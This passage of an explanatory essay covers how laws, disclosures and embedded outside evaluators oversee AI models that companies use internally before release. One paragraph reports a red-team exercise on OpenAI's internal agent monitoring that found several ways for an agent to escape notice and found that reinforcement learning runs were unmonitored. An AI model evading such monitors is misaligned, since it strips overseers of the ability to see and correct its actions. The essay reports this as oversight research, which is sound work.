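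The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Models above it count as posing "systemic risk" by default, and a developer that wants to offer one in the EU has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. It is less clear whether these duties apply to internal use. The Act's preamble suggests that they don't if a model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo sets out several readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment, and several exemptions that a company could invoke.

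A voluntary code of practice on complying with the Act covers more of the period before a model's release than the Act does. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout development. Their report to the EU's AI Office must describe how the model has been used, including to develop other models. This is about as close as any current rule comes to requiring companies to disclose what internal AI contributed to the next system. The report goes to the regulator, though, and the company has to publish at most a summary.

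Kwon and Casper describe three kinds of weakness in such laws. It is often unclear whether a law covers internal systems. Companies assess a system at one moment, although it keeps changing. And regulators depend on the company for nearly everything they know about the system.

Mythos Preview illustrates the last two. Anthropic retrained it several times while staff were using it, so an assessment of the February version would soon have been out of date. The risk report Anthropic published that month discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, so outsiders who relied on it would not have known that staff were using a much stronger one.

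### Disclosures and metrics

Some of the companies want stricter rules. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' voluntary safety policies to become compulsory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

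The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. AI Frontiers proposed that it start testing them earlier in development. This would give officials their own evidence about internal models, but would not by itself inform the public.

Companies have begun to publish estimates of AI's share of their research. These figures help explain how a developer uses its models, but outsiders can't calculate the release gap from them. They would need to know when most staff got each model and how it scored then on a test also run on public models. The release report required by SB 53 must include the release date but doesn't have to include the date of first internal use. Anthropic's disclosure for Mythos Preview shows that a company can publish that date without revealing how it built the model.

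A score from an early version could mislead, because post-training may improve the model considerably before launch. Companies would also have an incentive to delay the official start of internal use, for example by calling the first month testing. A rule would therefore have to define internal use by a minimum number of employees or amount of computing power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

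Outside evaluators can see some of what companies won't publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

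OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Researchers with inside access have found problems that would have been very hard to find from outside. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own agents, conducted by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra.

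METR and the others have less power than bank examiners because they work by agreement with the companies. The law prevents a bank from dismissing its examiners or narrowing what they look at, whereas Anthropic could drop a planned check and redact important evidence when METR assessed its research speed.

Six evaluators can't follow thousands of employees and far more agents, so they have to choose what to examine, often with the company's help. If they find something alarming, they can report it but can't stop the work.

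Even a frank report can be out of date by the time it is published. METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its staff finished working there, so the findings were still current. If a company asked for a two-month delay, the report might describe models that the company had already replaced.
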